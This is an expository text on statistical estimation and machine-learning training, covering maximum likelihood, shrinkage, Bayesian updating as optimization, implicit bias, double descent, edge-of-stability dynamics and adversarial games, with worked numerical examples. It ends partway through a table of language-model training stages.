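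In maximum likelihood, the penalty comes from a model of how the data arose. The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability (for continuous measurements, the probability density) of the observed data under the model if that value is correct. If a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 and p is its probability of heads, the likelihood of p is p⁷(1 − p)³. The likelihood peaks at p = 0.7, where it is about 0.0022, compared with about 0.0010 at p = 0.5. Logarithms turn products into sums, so maximizing the likelihood is the same as minimizing the sum of −log f(xᵢ; θ), where f is the probability or density of one observation. Maximum likelihood is therefore a form of M-estimation. With normally distributed (bell-curve) errors, it gives the same answer as least squares.

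Knowing that a value maximizes the likelihood doesn't explain why it should be close to the truth. Karl Pearson made that complaint in 1916, when he rejected a short paper by Fisher for lacking a clear rationale for choosing estimates this way. He pointed to a footnote by Kirstine Smith, who had objected that the method maximizes a density rather than a probability. Stigler thinks Fisher had this challenge in mind when he set out to show that maximum likelihood gives estimates with the smallest errors.

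### Comparing rules

Statisticians compare rules by choosing a loss, such as squared error, and averaging each rule's loss over repeated samples. This average is the rule's risk. For squared error, the risk is the mean squared error, which equals the variance of the estimates plus the square of their bias. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true value.

Risk depends on the unknown true value. If a statistician tosses a coin 100 times and gets h heads, the estimate h/100 has mean squared error p(1 − p)/100. A rule that ignores the tosses and always answers 0.5 has mean squared error (p − 0.5)², which is zero if the coin is fair. No useful rule can match that, so no useful rule is best for every p. Each rule has a whole curve of scores where an objective function needs a single number, and "the best rule" means nothing until someone says how to compare curves. Statisticians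 have several standards:

- A *minimum-variance unbiased* estimator has zero bias and, whatever the true value, the smallest variance of any estimator with zero bias. The share of heads, h/100, is one.
- A *minimax* estimator has the smallest worst-case risk. For the coin it is (h + 5)/110, whose mean squared error is about 0.0021 for every p. That of h/100 reaches 0.0025 when p is 0.5.
- An *admissible* estimator is one that no other rule dominates, where dominating means doing at least as well for every true value and better for some.
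- A *consistent* estimator converges on the true value as the data grow.
- An *asymptotically efficient* estimator is consistent and, in large samples, has the smallest variance attainable, subject to conditions that exclude some freak rules.

The standards can conflict. If p is 0.1, the minimax rule has more than twice the mean squared error of h/100. Admissibility alone is a weak standard, since even the rule that always estimates p as 0.5 is admissible.

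### Three estimates of a variance

Suppose a statistician draws 10 values from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. To estimate the variance, it is natural to start with S, the sum of squared distances from the sample mean. If the true variance is 1, S has a mean of 9 and a variance of 18 over repeated samples, so dividing S by c gives an estimate with bias 9/c − 1 and variance 18/c².

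| Divisor | Average estimate | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.180 | 0.010 | 0.190 |
| 11 | 0.818 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.182 |

Maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared deviations by 10. Dividing by 9 gives the minimum-variance unbiased estimator, and dividing by 11 gives the lowest mean squared error of any divisor. Changing the true variance scales all three errors by the same factor, so dividing by 11 always has a lower mean squared error than maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood is therefore inadmissible here under squared error.

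The best divisor depends on the loss. Squared error favours low estimates of a variance, because an estimate can be too low by at most the true value but too high by any amount. Another loss in use is r − log r − 1, where r is the estimate divided by the true variance. This loss becomes very large as r approaches zero, and the best divisor under it is 9.

Even maximum likelihood does not completely determine the divisor. It gives a different answer when applied to the distribution of S alone, dividing by 9 in this example. Fisher praised the method in 1912 without noticing this, as Stigler points out.

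### Ten means at once

Charles Stein's 1956 result is harder to dismiss than the variance example, which involves only a small bias. *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (2012) calls it "probably the most startling statistical discovery of the past century". Suppose a statistician has one measurement Xᵢ of each of d unknown means θ₁, …, θ_d, with independent normal errors of variance 1. The usual estimate of each mean is its own measurement. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) notes in this rule's favor that it is the maximum-likelihood estimator, the best unbiased estimator and a minimax estimator. The rule's total squared error averages d, but the rule is inadmissible if d is 3 or more.

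Willard James and Stein published a rule that dominates it in 1961. In the notation of *Kernel Mean Estimation and Stein's Effect* (2013), with variance 1, the rule multiplies every measurement by

1 − (d − 2)/‖X‖²,

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared measurements. If d = 10 and ‖X‖² = 16, for example, the factor is 1 − 8/16, so every estimate is half its measurement.

To find the risk for d = 10, write the error of each estimate as (Xᵢ − θᵢ) − 8Xᵢ/‖X‖², square it and add up. The total has three parts:

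1. The squares of Xᵢ − θᵢ average 10 in total.
2. The cross terms contribute −16 times the average of Σ(Xᵢ − θᵢ)Xᵢ/‖X‖². For normal errors, an identity due to Stein makes that average equal to 8 times the average of 1/‖X‖², so this part is −128 times the average of 1/‖X‖².
3. The squares of the correction contribute 64 times the average of 1/‖X‖².

The risk is therefore 10 minus 64 times the average of 1/‖X‖². Since 1/‖X‖² is always positive, the risk is below 10 whatever the true means are. If they are all zero, the average of 1/‖X‖² is 1/8 and the risk is 2. If their squares add up to 1,000, the risk is about 9.94, only slightly below 10. The same result holds for shrinking toward any fixed point other than zero.

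Shrinkage lowers the total risk but can make individual estimates worse. Suppose nine of the true means are zero and the tenth is √10, or about 3.16. The total risk falls from 10 to about 6.2, but the expected squared error for the tenth mean rises from 1 to about 2.9, while the error for each of the others falls to about 0.37. A laboratory that wants a small total error over ten blood samples should shrink, even though the patient with the tenth sample would be better off with the raw measurement. *Why the Decision Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* (2012) objects to judging estimators by an overall loss. The objection is a good one where each mean matters separately, but it doesn't change the mathematical result, so someone who cares about the total has no reason to keep the usual rule.

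The James–Stein rule can itself be improved by the same standard. When ‖X‖² is below 8, the factor is negative, so every estimate has the opposite sign to its measurement. Replacing negative factors with zero gives a rule that dominates the original.

### When parameters multiply with the data

In both cases so far, maximum likelihood would at least approach the truth as the statistician added measurements of the same quantities, but in the Neyman–Scott problem it does not. Suppose a laboratory measures each of n objects twice. Each object has its own unknown mean, and the measurement errors are normal with the same unknown variance σ². Maximum likelihood estimates each object's mean by the average of its two readings, and σ² by the average squared distance of the 2n readings from their objects' averages.

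If the two readings of an object differ by D, each lies D/2 from their average, so the average squared distance for that object is D²/4. D² averages 2σ², because two independent errors contribute to it. As the laboratory measures more objects, the estimate of σ² therefore converges to σ²/2, half the true value. *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics* (2008) gives the limit for k readings of each object as (1 − 1/k)σ². This is the same bias as in the earlier variance example, where a single group of 10 readings gave an average of 0.9. More readings in that group would have removed the bias, but measuring more objects does not shrink it here, because each new object adds another unknown mean.

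Abraham Wald described a more general version of this case in a letter to Jerzy Neyman in 1938, and Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published the simpler one in 1948. Statisticians still disagree about whether the method or the model is at fault. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) treats the case as evidence against the principle of maximum likelihood. *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) blames the model, which it considers ill-defined because two readings can never determine an object's mean, and it recommends scepticism about any method that gives a consistent answer in such a model. That goes too far, because the laboratory can estimate σ² consistently by doubling the maximum-likelihood estimate, even though it cannot learn the individual means. The choice of model does matter, though. If one treats the objects' means as a random sample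 from a distribution, the number of parameters stops growing, and maximum likelihood is consistent under mild conditions.

Sometimes the likelihood has no maximum. One example is a mixture of two normal distributions with unknown means and variances. If one mean is exactly equal to an observation and the variance around it shrinks to zero, the likelihood rises without limit, even though the fitted "group" contains a single point. Stigler remarks that in complex problems a statistician may have to look for a local maximum or restrict the parameters. The useful estimate is then a local maximum, and moving from it toward parameter values with unbounded likelihood would make the estimate worse.

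### When maximum likelihood is efficient

Maximum likelihood nonetheless has strong support in many ordinary problems. The maximum-likelihood estimator is consistent and asymptotically efficient if the model is correct, the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, the likelihood is smooth, the true value is not at the edge of its range, different parameter values imply different distributions, and some further technical conditions hold.

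The benchmark for efficiency is the Fisher information, I(θ). Over repeated samples, the slope of the log-likelihood at the true value of θ has mean zero and variance I(θ). In 1925 Fisher considered any estimator T whose values are approximately normal around the truth with variance V. He divided the variance of the slope into variance between samples with different values of T and variance among samples with the same value. The first part equals 1/V and cannot exceed the total, so 1/V ≤ I(θ), which means V is at least 1/I(θ). In large samples the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimator approaches this limit. For 100 coin tosses the limit is p(1 − p)/100, which is exactly the variance of h/100.

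Harold Hotelling wrote to Fisher in 1930 doubting that such results held generally, and in 1951 Joseph Hodges produced a counterexample. One version estimates the mean θ of a normal distribution with variance 1 by the sample mean, but changes the estimate to 0 whenever the sample mean is within n^(−1/4) of 0, where n is the sample size. As n grows, this rule does far better than maximum likelihood if θ is exactly 0, and matches it for any other fixed θ because the change eventually stops happening.

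The same rule does much worse than the sample mean at some values of θ near 0. With 10,000 observations, the cutoff is 0.1 and the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.01. If θ is 0.05, the rule nearly always gives an estimate of 0, so its squared error is about 0.0025, 25 times that of the sample mean. Lucien Le Cam showed that the values of θ at which a rule can beat the limit in this way have zero total length on the number line. The efficiency claim still holds, but only under certain conditions. Stigler admits that defending Fisher's proofs by assuming whatever they need "flirts with tautology", though he thinks Fisher's own conditions were mostly clear.

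Asymptotic efficiency also cannot distinguish estimators that differ only in small samples. With 1,000 observations and a true variance of 1, the three variance estimators have mean squared errors of 0.002002, 0.001999 and 0.001998. All three are asymptotically efficient, but only one maximizes the likelihood.

### When the model is wrong

If no parameter value makes the model correct, there is no true value to estimate. Maximum likelihood still minimizes the average of −log f(xᵢ; θ) over the data. As Bissiri, Holmes and Walker explain in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013), this average approaches the average over the real distribution f₀ as the sample grows, and the value of θ that minimizes the average over f₀ also minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from f₀ to the model. This divergence is the average, under f₀, of log(f₀(x)/f(x; θ)). It is zero if the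 two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Under suitable conditions, the estimate converges to the parameter value that makes the divergence smallest.

The member of the model family closest to the true distribution can still be badly wrong. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, in which short waits are common and long ones rare. A statistician who fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood will end up with mean 1 and variance 1. Both numbers are right, but the fitted curve gives a 16% probability to waits of less than zero. If the statistician instead assumes errors whose log-density falls in proportion to their size, the maximum likelihood estimate is the sample median, which converges to 0.69. The assumption about errors can therefore decide whether the "centre" is the mean or the median. More generally, an M-estimate tends toward the value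 with the lowest expected penalty, or population risk, whether or not that is the quantity the statistician wanted.

### Averaging over parameter values

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution rather than a single value. The prior spreads probability over the possible parameter values before the data arrive. The posterior distribution is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Predictions average over the posterior.

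If a coin lands heads three times in three tosses, the maximum likelihood estimate of p, the probability of heads, is 1, which implies that tails is impossible. With a prior that is uniform between 0 and 1, the posterior is proportional to p³. Its highest point is also p = 1, but the probability of heads on the next toss, averaged over the whole posterior, is 4/5. Calculating this requires multiplying and averaging, with no search for a best p. A Bayesian who needs to report one number can choose the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the posterior mean for squared error and the posterior median for absolute error. That choice is an optimization, but it comes after the inference and depends on a loss function that is not part of the posterior.

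Averaging does not automatically fix the earlier problems. *RKL* (2017) notes that the highest point of the posterior, a popular Bayesian estimate, is also inconsistent in the Neyman–Scott problem. The James–Stein rule, however, has a natural Bayesian interpretation, which *The Bayesian Way* (2025) sets out. If the true means come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², the posterior mean multiplies each measurement by 1 − 1/(1 + τ²). Estimating 1/(1 + τ²) from the data gives the James–Stein factor.

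*The Bayesian Way* also counts results about admissibility as strong support for Bayesian methods. Under suitable conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayesian rule for some prior, or a limit of such rules. But that prior may be absurd. For example, the rule that always estimates a coin's chance of heads as 0.5 is Bayesian under a prior that puts all its probability on the coin being fair.

### The posterior as an optimum

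There is a reply to the claim that Bayesian inference averages instead of optimizing. The posterior is itself the solution of an optimization problem, in which the options are probability distributions over θ instead of single values. Imre Csiszár, and Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, showed this in 1975, and Arnold Zellner rediscovered it in 1988. For each distribution q, the objective is

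average under q of [−log p(data | θ)] + KL(q‖prior),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is smallest when q puts all its probability on the maximum-likelihood value. The second penalizes q for moving away from the prior. Together they equal KL(q‖posterior) − log Z, where Z is the total that rescales the posterior. Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q is the posterior, so the posterior is the unique minimum.

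For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time, and it lands heads once. Bayes' rule raises the probability that the coin is biased from 0.5 to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. The objective is 0.357 at this updated probability, compared with 0.399 at the prior and 0.799 at complete confidence in the biased coin, even though complete confidence fits the observed flip better.

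Bissiri and colleagues use this form to generalize Bayes' rule. They replace −log p with any loss l(θ, x), which gives a posterior proportional to the prior times exp(−l). One could then update beliefs about a median using the loss |θ − x|, without modelling the rest of the distribution. They also require coherence, meaning that updating on two observations in turn must give the same result as updating on both together. They prove that the penalty for moving away from the prior must then be the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

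Multiplying a loss by a positive number w leaves the best single value unchanged but changes the posterior, so the scale of the loss must also be chosen. In the coin example, w = 2 has the same effect as seeing a second head and raises the probability of the biased coin to 0.76. With w = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and with a very large w it concentrates around the maximum-likelihood value. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to set w but don't recommend one. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that the posterior keeps its probabilistic meaning only if w is properly calibrated against the prior.

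Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, relax the scheme further with a "Rule of Three", which lets the statistician choose the loss, the divergence and the set of distributions allowed as answers. They also draw the strong conclusion from the original result that anyone who uses a Bayesian posterior "conducts inference by solving an optimization problem".

That conclusion is right about the answer but not about the procedure. Someone who multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales gets the minimizing distribution without comparing it with any other. The minimization also selects a distribution rather than a single value of θ, and predictions still average over that distribution.

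The triviality problem arises here too, because any measure of divergence from the posterior is smallest at the posterior. Knoblauch and colleagues raise this problem and reply that the objective above is more meaningful. That objective depends only on the data, the model and the prior, so one can write it down before knowing the posterior. But this does not show that the posterior is a good basis for inference. Knoblauch and colleagues also say that the posterior is adequate if and only if the objective is, and that any faults in the prior or the model carry over to the objective.

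In variational inference, a computer actually carries out this minimization. Calculating the exact posterior often takes too much computation, so the computer searches a simpler family of distributions for the one with the lowest objective. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that the result is the best in the family by the standard that defines the exact posterior, but they acknowledge that approximations that are suboptimal by that standard often work better in practice. In a common family, the parameters are treated as independent, and the optimal member then tends to concentrate too tightly around the best-fitting values. A statistician who needs an accurate measure of uncertainty may therefore do better with a different objective.

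## Machine learning: training loss, later performance and the choice among solutions

Machine learning has the same difficulty as variational inference. The user cares how the model performs later, on new data, but the training algorithm usually lowers a different quantity.

### From the goal to the training step

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness, and who has already bought and tasted a few. The shopper's goal is to bring home good mangoes. Turning that goal into a training algorithm takes three substitutions:

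1. *Population risk replaces the goal.* Here it is the probability that the shopper's rule misjudges a mango picked at random from the market. It counts both kinds of mistake equally, although the shopper may mind a rotten mango more than a missed good one. It also assumes that future mangoes come from the same source as the tasted ones.
2. *Training loss replaces population risk*, since nobody can taste every mango. The formula usually changes too. A small change to the rule typically leaves the number of mistakes the same, so its slope gives gradient descent no direction. Engineers therefore use a smooth formula, such as −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.
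3. *A limited number of steps replaces the minimum of the training loss.* The algorithm stops at some point, often before reaching a minimum.

### Approximation, estimation and optimization error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, measure what the second and third substitutions cost. Let R be population risk and let F be the family of rules that the model can represent. They compare four rules: f\*, the best rule of all; f\*_F, the best rule in F; f_n, the rule in F with the lowest training loss on n examples; and f̃_n, the rule that the algorithm actually returns. The excess error of the returned rule is then

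R(f̃_n) − R(f\*) = [R(f\*_F) − R(f\*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f\*_F)] + [R(f̃_n) − R(f_n)].

The three brackets, averaged over possible training sets, are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error. Suppose the best possible rule misjudges 5% of mangoes, and the best straight line for separating good from bad misjudges 8%. The line that best fits the tasted mangoes misjudges 11% of all mangoes, and the line the algorithm returns misjudges 12%. The excess error of 7 percentage points consists of 3 points of approximation error, 3 of estimation error and 1 of optimization error.

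A larger family usually lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error. More data lowers the estimation error but takes longer to process. If data are scarce and computing time is plentiful, one can make the optimization error negligible. If computing time is the limit, minimizing the training loss only roughly can be better, because it leaves time to process more examples.

This explains why the stochastic version of gradient descent is useful. With a million examples, one step of ordinary gradient descent takes about as much computation as a million stochastic steps that use one example each. But ordinary gradient descent needs only a fixed number of extra steps to come ten times closer to the minimum, whereas the stochastic version needs ten times as many. For models that are linear in their parameters and have a convex loss, Bottou and Bousquet conclude that stochastic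 algorithms reach the lowest population risk in a given time "despite being the worst optimization algorithms".

### Early stopping

The optimization error is a difference between population risks, so it can be negative. Stopping before the training loss reaches its minimum can therefore give a better model.

Suppose a model predicts a mango's sweetness from its softness, with weight w₁, and from the number on its sticker, with weight w₂. The number is irrelevant, so the best weights are (1, 0), and the excess population risk is (w₁ − 1)² + 0.1w₂². But in the small training sample, the sweeter mangoes happen to have higher numbers, and the training loss is (w₁ − 1)² + 0.1(w₂ − 1)². Gradient descent starts at (0, 0) and takes steps of 0.25 times the slope. Each step halves w₁'s distance from 1 but reduces w₂'s by only 5%.

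| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Training loss | Excess population risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.100 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.144 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |

After 5 steps, the model has learned most of the real pattern and little of the accidental one. For this training set, the estimation error is 0.1 and the optimization error is −0.094.

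Early stopping helps here because gradient descent learns the accidental pattern slowly. If the sticker number mattered and the best w₂ were 1, the excess population risk would equal the training loss, and stopping after 5 steps would leave it at 0.061 instead of 0. Engineers therefore hold out some data as a validation set and stop training when performance on that set gets worse.

### Different models with the same loss

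In the mango example the training loss has a single lowest point. A network with more parameters than training examples can have infinitely many. The simplest case has two weights and one example. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the example has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 2. With squared error, the loss is

(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²,

which is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2.

The slope is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2) for both weights, so each step changes them by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ stays constant. Gradient descent therefore ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (3, −1) if it starts from (2, −2). Both models have zero loss, so the loss can't be used to choose between them, even though for the input (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.

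A training algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of the lowest-loss models rather than others. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when many models fit the data perfectly, gradient descent on squared error, starting from the origin, ends at the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. In the example, those weights are (1, 1).

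Changing the algorithm also changes the solution. If the steps for w₁ are nine times as large as those for w₂, training from (0, 0) ends at (1.8, 0.2), and the prediction for (1, 0) is 1.8.

### A loss without a minimum

Soudry and colleagues study a case in which the training loss has no minimum. A linear classifier with weights w answers "yes" to an example x if w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … is positive and "no" if it is negative. The label y is 1 for examples whose correct answer is "yes" and −1 for the others. The data are separable if some w classifies every training example correctly, which means that y(w·x) is positive for all of them.

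The usual loss for one example is log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))). If y(w·x) is 1, the loss is 0.313. Doubling all the weights leaves every answer the same but lowers this loss to 0.127, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.018. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so no finite weights are optimal.

The direction of the weights does settle down, and it determines every answer. Soudry and colleagues prove that after t steps

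w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the smallest set of weights for which y(w·x) is at least 1 for every example, and ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. The direction of ŵ gives the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

The loss has no explicit margin term, but the margin matters because each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−y(w·x)). If y(w·x) is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to determine the direction of every step. Unlike in the two-weight example, the starting point doesn't affect the final direction of the weights.

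Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the distance from that direction usually falls only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving the distance that remains after a thousand steps takes about a million steps in total.

Soudry and colleagues also trained an image-recognition network for 4,000 passes through its data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, which would normally be a reason to stop training. Yet the share of validation images that the network misclassified fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

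The linear theory suggests why the loss rises. As the weights grow, the model assigns higher probabilities to all its answers, including the wrong ones, and a wrong answer with a high probability adds a lot to the loss. Soudry and colleagues recommend tracking the share of mistakes instead. That is right for someone who only needs the correct label, but a doctor who needs a reliable probability of disease should still worry about the rising loss.

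*Position* (2026) reports that later work extended the maximum-margin result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. A large margin can help explain good performance on new data, because theorems bound the population risk of classifiers with large margins. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives this explanation for the linear case. This explanation is less informative for deep networks because, as Soudry and colleagues point out, a non-linear network can have many maximum-margin solutions, and it isn't clear in general what a preference for small weights implies about the network's answers.

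### Random labels

Researchers had expected that a limit on the family of rules would explain why training works. The capacity of a family is, roughly, its ability to fit arbitrary labels. If this capacity is finite, with enough data the training error will probably be close to the population risk for every rule in the family. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this the fundamental result of the classical theory. It holds for any source of data, provided the examples are drawn independently from that source.

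*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made that explanation hard to accept for neural networks. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and replaced the training labels with random ones. They then trained standard networks without changing the settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their error on new images was about 90%, the same as for guessing.

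In the experiment, ordinary training reached rules that fit random labels, which counts against the idea that training reaches only a small and simple part of the huge family of rules a network can represent. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual regularizers, which are methods meant to stop a model from fitting noise. With the true labels, the networks still did well on new images, though slightly less well than before. A training error near zero therefore goes with low population risk when the labels are true and very high population risk when they are random, even with the same network and algorithm.

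In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a related pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as classical theory suggests. Once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly, the error can fall again. Beyond that size many solutions fit the data perfectly, as in the two-weight example, so the error on new data depends on which one training finds.

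### Is simplicity the explanation?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this requires a new theory. A model that can fit anything can still do well on new data if it is biased toward simple fits when they are available. His example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, trained with a penalty that increases with the power. It fits a straight line if the data lie on one, and it can also fit pure noise. He traces double descent to work from 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model.

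Wilson also cites a theorem that applies to individual models. Before seeing the data, give each possible model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. If error ranges from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

population risk ≤ training error + √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/(2n)].

One can set P(h) = 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits needed to write the model in a suitable code. For 50,000 training images, δ = 0.05 and a model that takes 1,000 bits, the last term is about 0.08. If that model makes no training errors, it probably misclassifies at most about 8% of new images.

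By contrast, recording a random choice among ten labels for each of 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits. Describing a model that has memorized those labels will almost always take about that many bits, which makes the last term about 1.07. Since error cannot exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing, as it should for random labels. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a real network with millions of parameters.

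Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such bounds exist but deny that they explain why networks do well. The bound is tight only if the models that fit the data are also short in the chosen code. The theorem does not guarantee this, and a model that is short in one code may be long in another. Counting parameters is no more reliable, since the family of curves sin(αx) has one parameter, α, but infinite capacity. They conclude that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

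The two positions are more compatible than they sound. The theorem holds for any weights fixed in advance, so it can certify a particular network after training, but it does not explain why training on photographs produces networks that compress well. Wilson argues that this happens because large networks and real-world data both tend towards simple patterns. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider it too strong to assume that the world in general is simple. They suggest that part of the answer may be how people collect and classify data, or assumptions that hold only for particular tasks.

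### What the training algorithm adds

Step size can also affect which model training finds. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature a, a step of η times the slope multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa. If a is 20 and η is 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so gradient descent jumps from side to side but gets closer to the bottom. If η is 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and each jump is larger than the last. Gradient descent gets closer to the bottom only if the curvature is less than 2/η.

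Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with ordinary gradient descent on all the data at once and measured the sharpness of the training loss, meaning its curvature in the direction where it curves most. Sharpness rose during training until it reached 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

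In one test, the step size η was reduced from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training. The sharpness had levelled off at about 200, and it immediately began to rise again towards the new limit of 300. The step size therefore acts like a constraint on sharpness, although the loss contains no such constraint. Smaller steps can avoid the limit, but they make training slower. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

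Cohen and colleagues did not know why sharpness rises, or whether sharp solutions differ in any important way from others. In stochastic gradient descent, sharpness does not level off at a fixed value, although step size still affects it strongly. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that shows edge-of-stability behaviour and proves why its final sharpness is close to 2/η. Theorists are still working on the general case, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

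*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should choose training algorithms for the kind of model they produce as well as for speed. In its experiments, small networks learned three versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent or AdamW. AdamW, a common method, adapts the step size for each parameter separately, while Shampoo also takes account of how a change in one parameter affects the slopes for others. The networks in each comparison had the same starting weights, but the one trained with Shampoo represented the digits in fewer dimensions.

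Pascanu and colleagues present these experiments as illustrations, much like thought experiments. The experiments don't show that the same differences appear in large models. Pascanu and colleagues also raise an objection to their own position, that rewriting the model could have the same effect as changing the algorithm. This happens in the two-weight example if one writes w₁ as 3v and trains v with ordinary steps. Then w₁ moves nine times as fast, and training from (0, 0) again ends at (1.8, 0.2). They reply that changing the algorithm may be easier, especially if someone else has already trained the model and its design is fixed.

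Wilson argues that the algorithm matters less. He cites experiments in which researchers drew network weights at random until they found a set with low training loss. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. He infers that, among low-loss models, those that do well on new data vastly outnumber the rest, so almost any search will find one. But these experiments measured accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data. Two networks can be equally accurate on such data and still differ in how much they forget when they learn a second task, so Wilson's evidence does not contradict that of Pascanu and colleagues.

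### Training as a game

So far, the training loss has been a fixed function of the parameters. If two models train against each other, each one's loss changes whenever the other model changes. The simplest example is

min over x, max over y of xy.

One player controls x and tries to lower xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The slope of xy is y for the first player and x for the second. If both players follow their slopes in very small steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The rate of change of x² + y² is then 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the point (x, y) circles (0, 0) at a constant distance. The game's only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0), which the players never reach unless they start there.

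With steps of ordinary size, players who move at the same time get farther from the equilibrium. If each player moves by η times their slope, each step multiplies x² + y², the squared distance from the equilibrium, by 1 + η². For η = 0.1, the players are about 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium after 100 steps as they were at the start.

Each player always follows the slope of its own objective correctly. But no single function can fall throughout the motion, because the function would return to its starting value whenever the players return to their starting point, which they keep doing. The same is true of the cycle of lizard types under natural selection.

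Generative adversarial networks use this kind of training to produce realistic images. One network, the generator, makes images, and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In a very small version, every real "image" is the number 0 and the generator always produces the number x. The discriminator gives any number z the score yz and adjusts y so that generated numbers score higher than real ones. The difference between the scores is yx − y·0 = xy, so this is the circling game. Designers of such systems can prevent the circling by changing the objective or the steps. For example, adding −cx to the first player's rate and −cy to the second's pulls both towards zero, and the players spiral in to the equilibrium.

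The losses are also hard to interpret. If the generator's images match the real ones perfectly, the best discriminator gives every image a 50% chance of being real. A badly trained discriminator may do the same even when the images are poor, so an engineer needs a separate test of image quality.

In self-play, a system learns a game by playing against copies of itself. In a game such as chess, where one side's win is the other's loss and each copy is equally likely to move first, the average score against an identical copy is zero however well the system plays. Progress therefore has to be measured against other opponents, such as earlier versions of the system. In rock-paper-scissors, learning to beat the current version can take the system from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Self-play can work much better in games where a player who beats the current version usually beats the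 earlier ones too. Training against a collection of past versions makes cycles less likely.

### Data that depend on the model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability. If the rewards and the surroundings stay the same, the expected reward is a fixed function of the policy's parameters, and training tries to increase it. But the data change as the policy changes, because the policy determines which actions the system tries.

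Suppose action A always pays 1 and action B always pays 2. If the policy chooses B with probability p, the expected reward is 1 + p, which is highest at p = 1. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the parameter that training adjusts. The slope of the expected reward with respect to θ is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. When p is 0.01, there is also a 37% chance that the policy never chooses B in 100 attempts. Those attempts then provide no evidence that B pays more, and training may make A even more likely.

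In reinforcement learning, a model's mistakes can keep it from collecting the examples that would correct them, so it needs some way to keep trying actions that currently look worse. A fixed set of labelled examples does not have this problem, because the model's mistakes do not remove any examples.

### Language models

Language-model training combines several of these processes. Developers differ in the details, but the common stages are as follows.

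| Stage | Source of the data | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) | A collection of text | Fixed loss |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | A set of written answers | Fixed loss |
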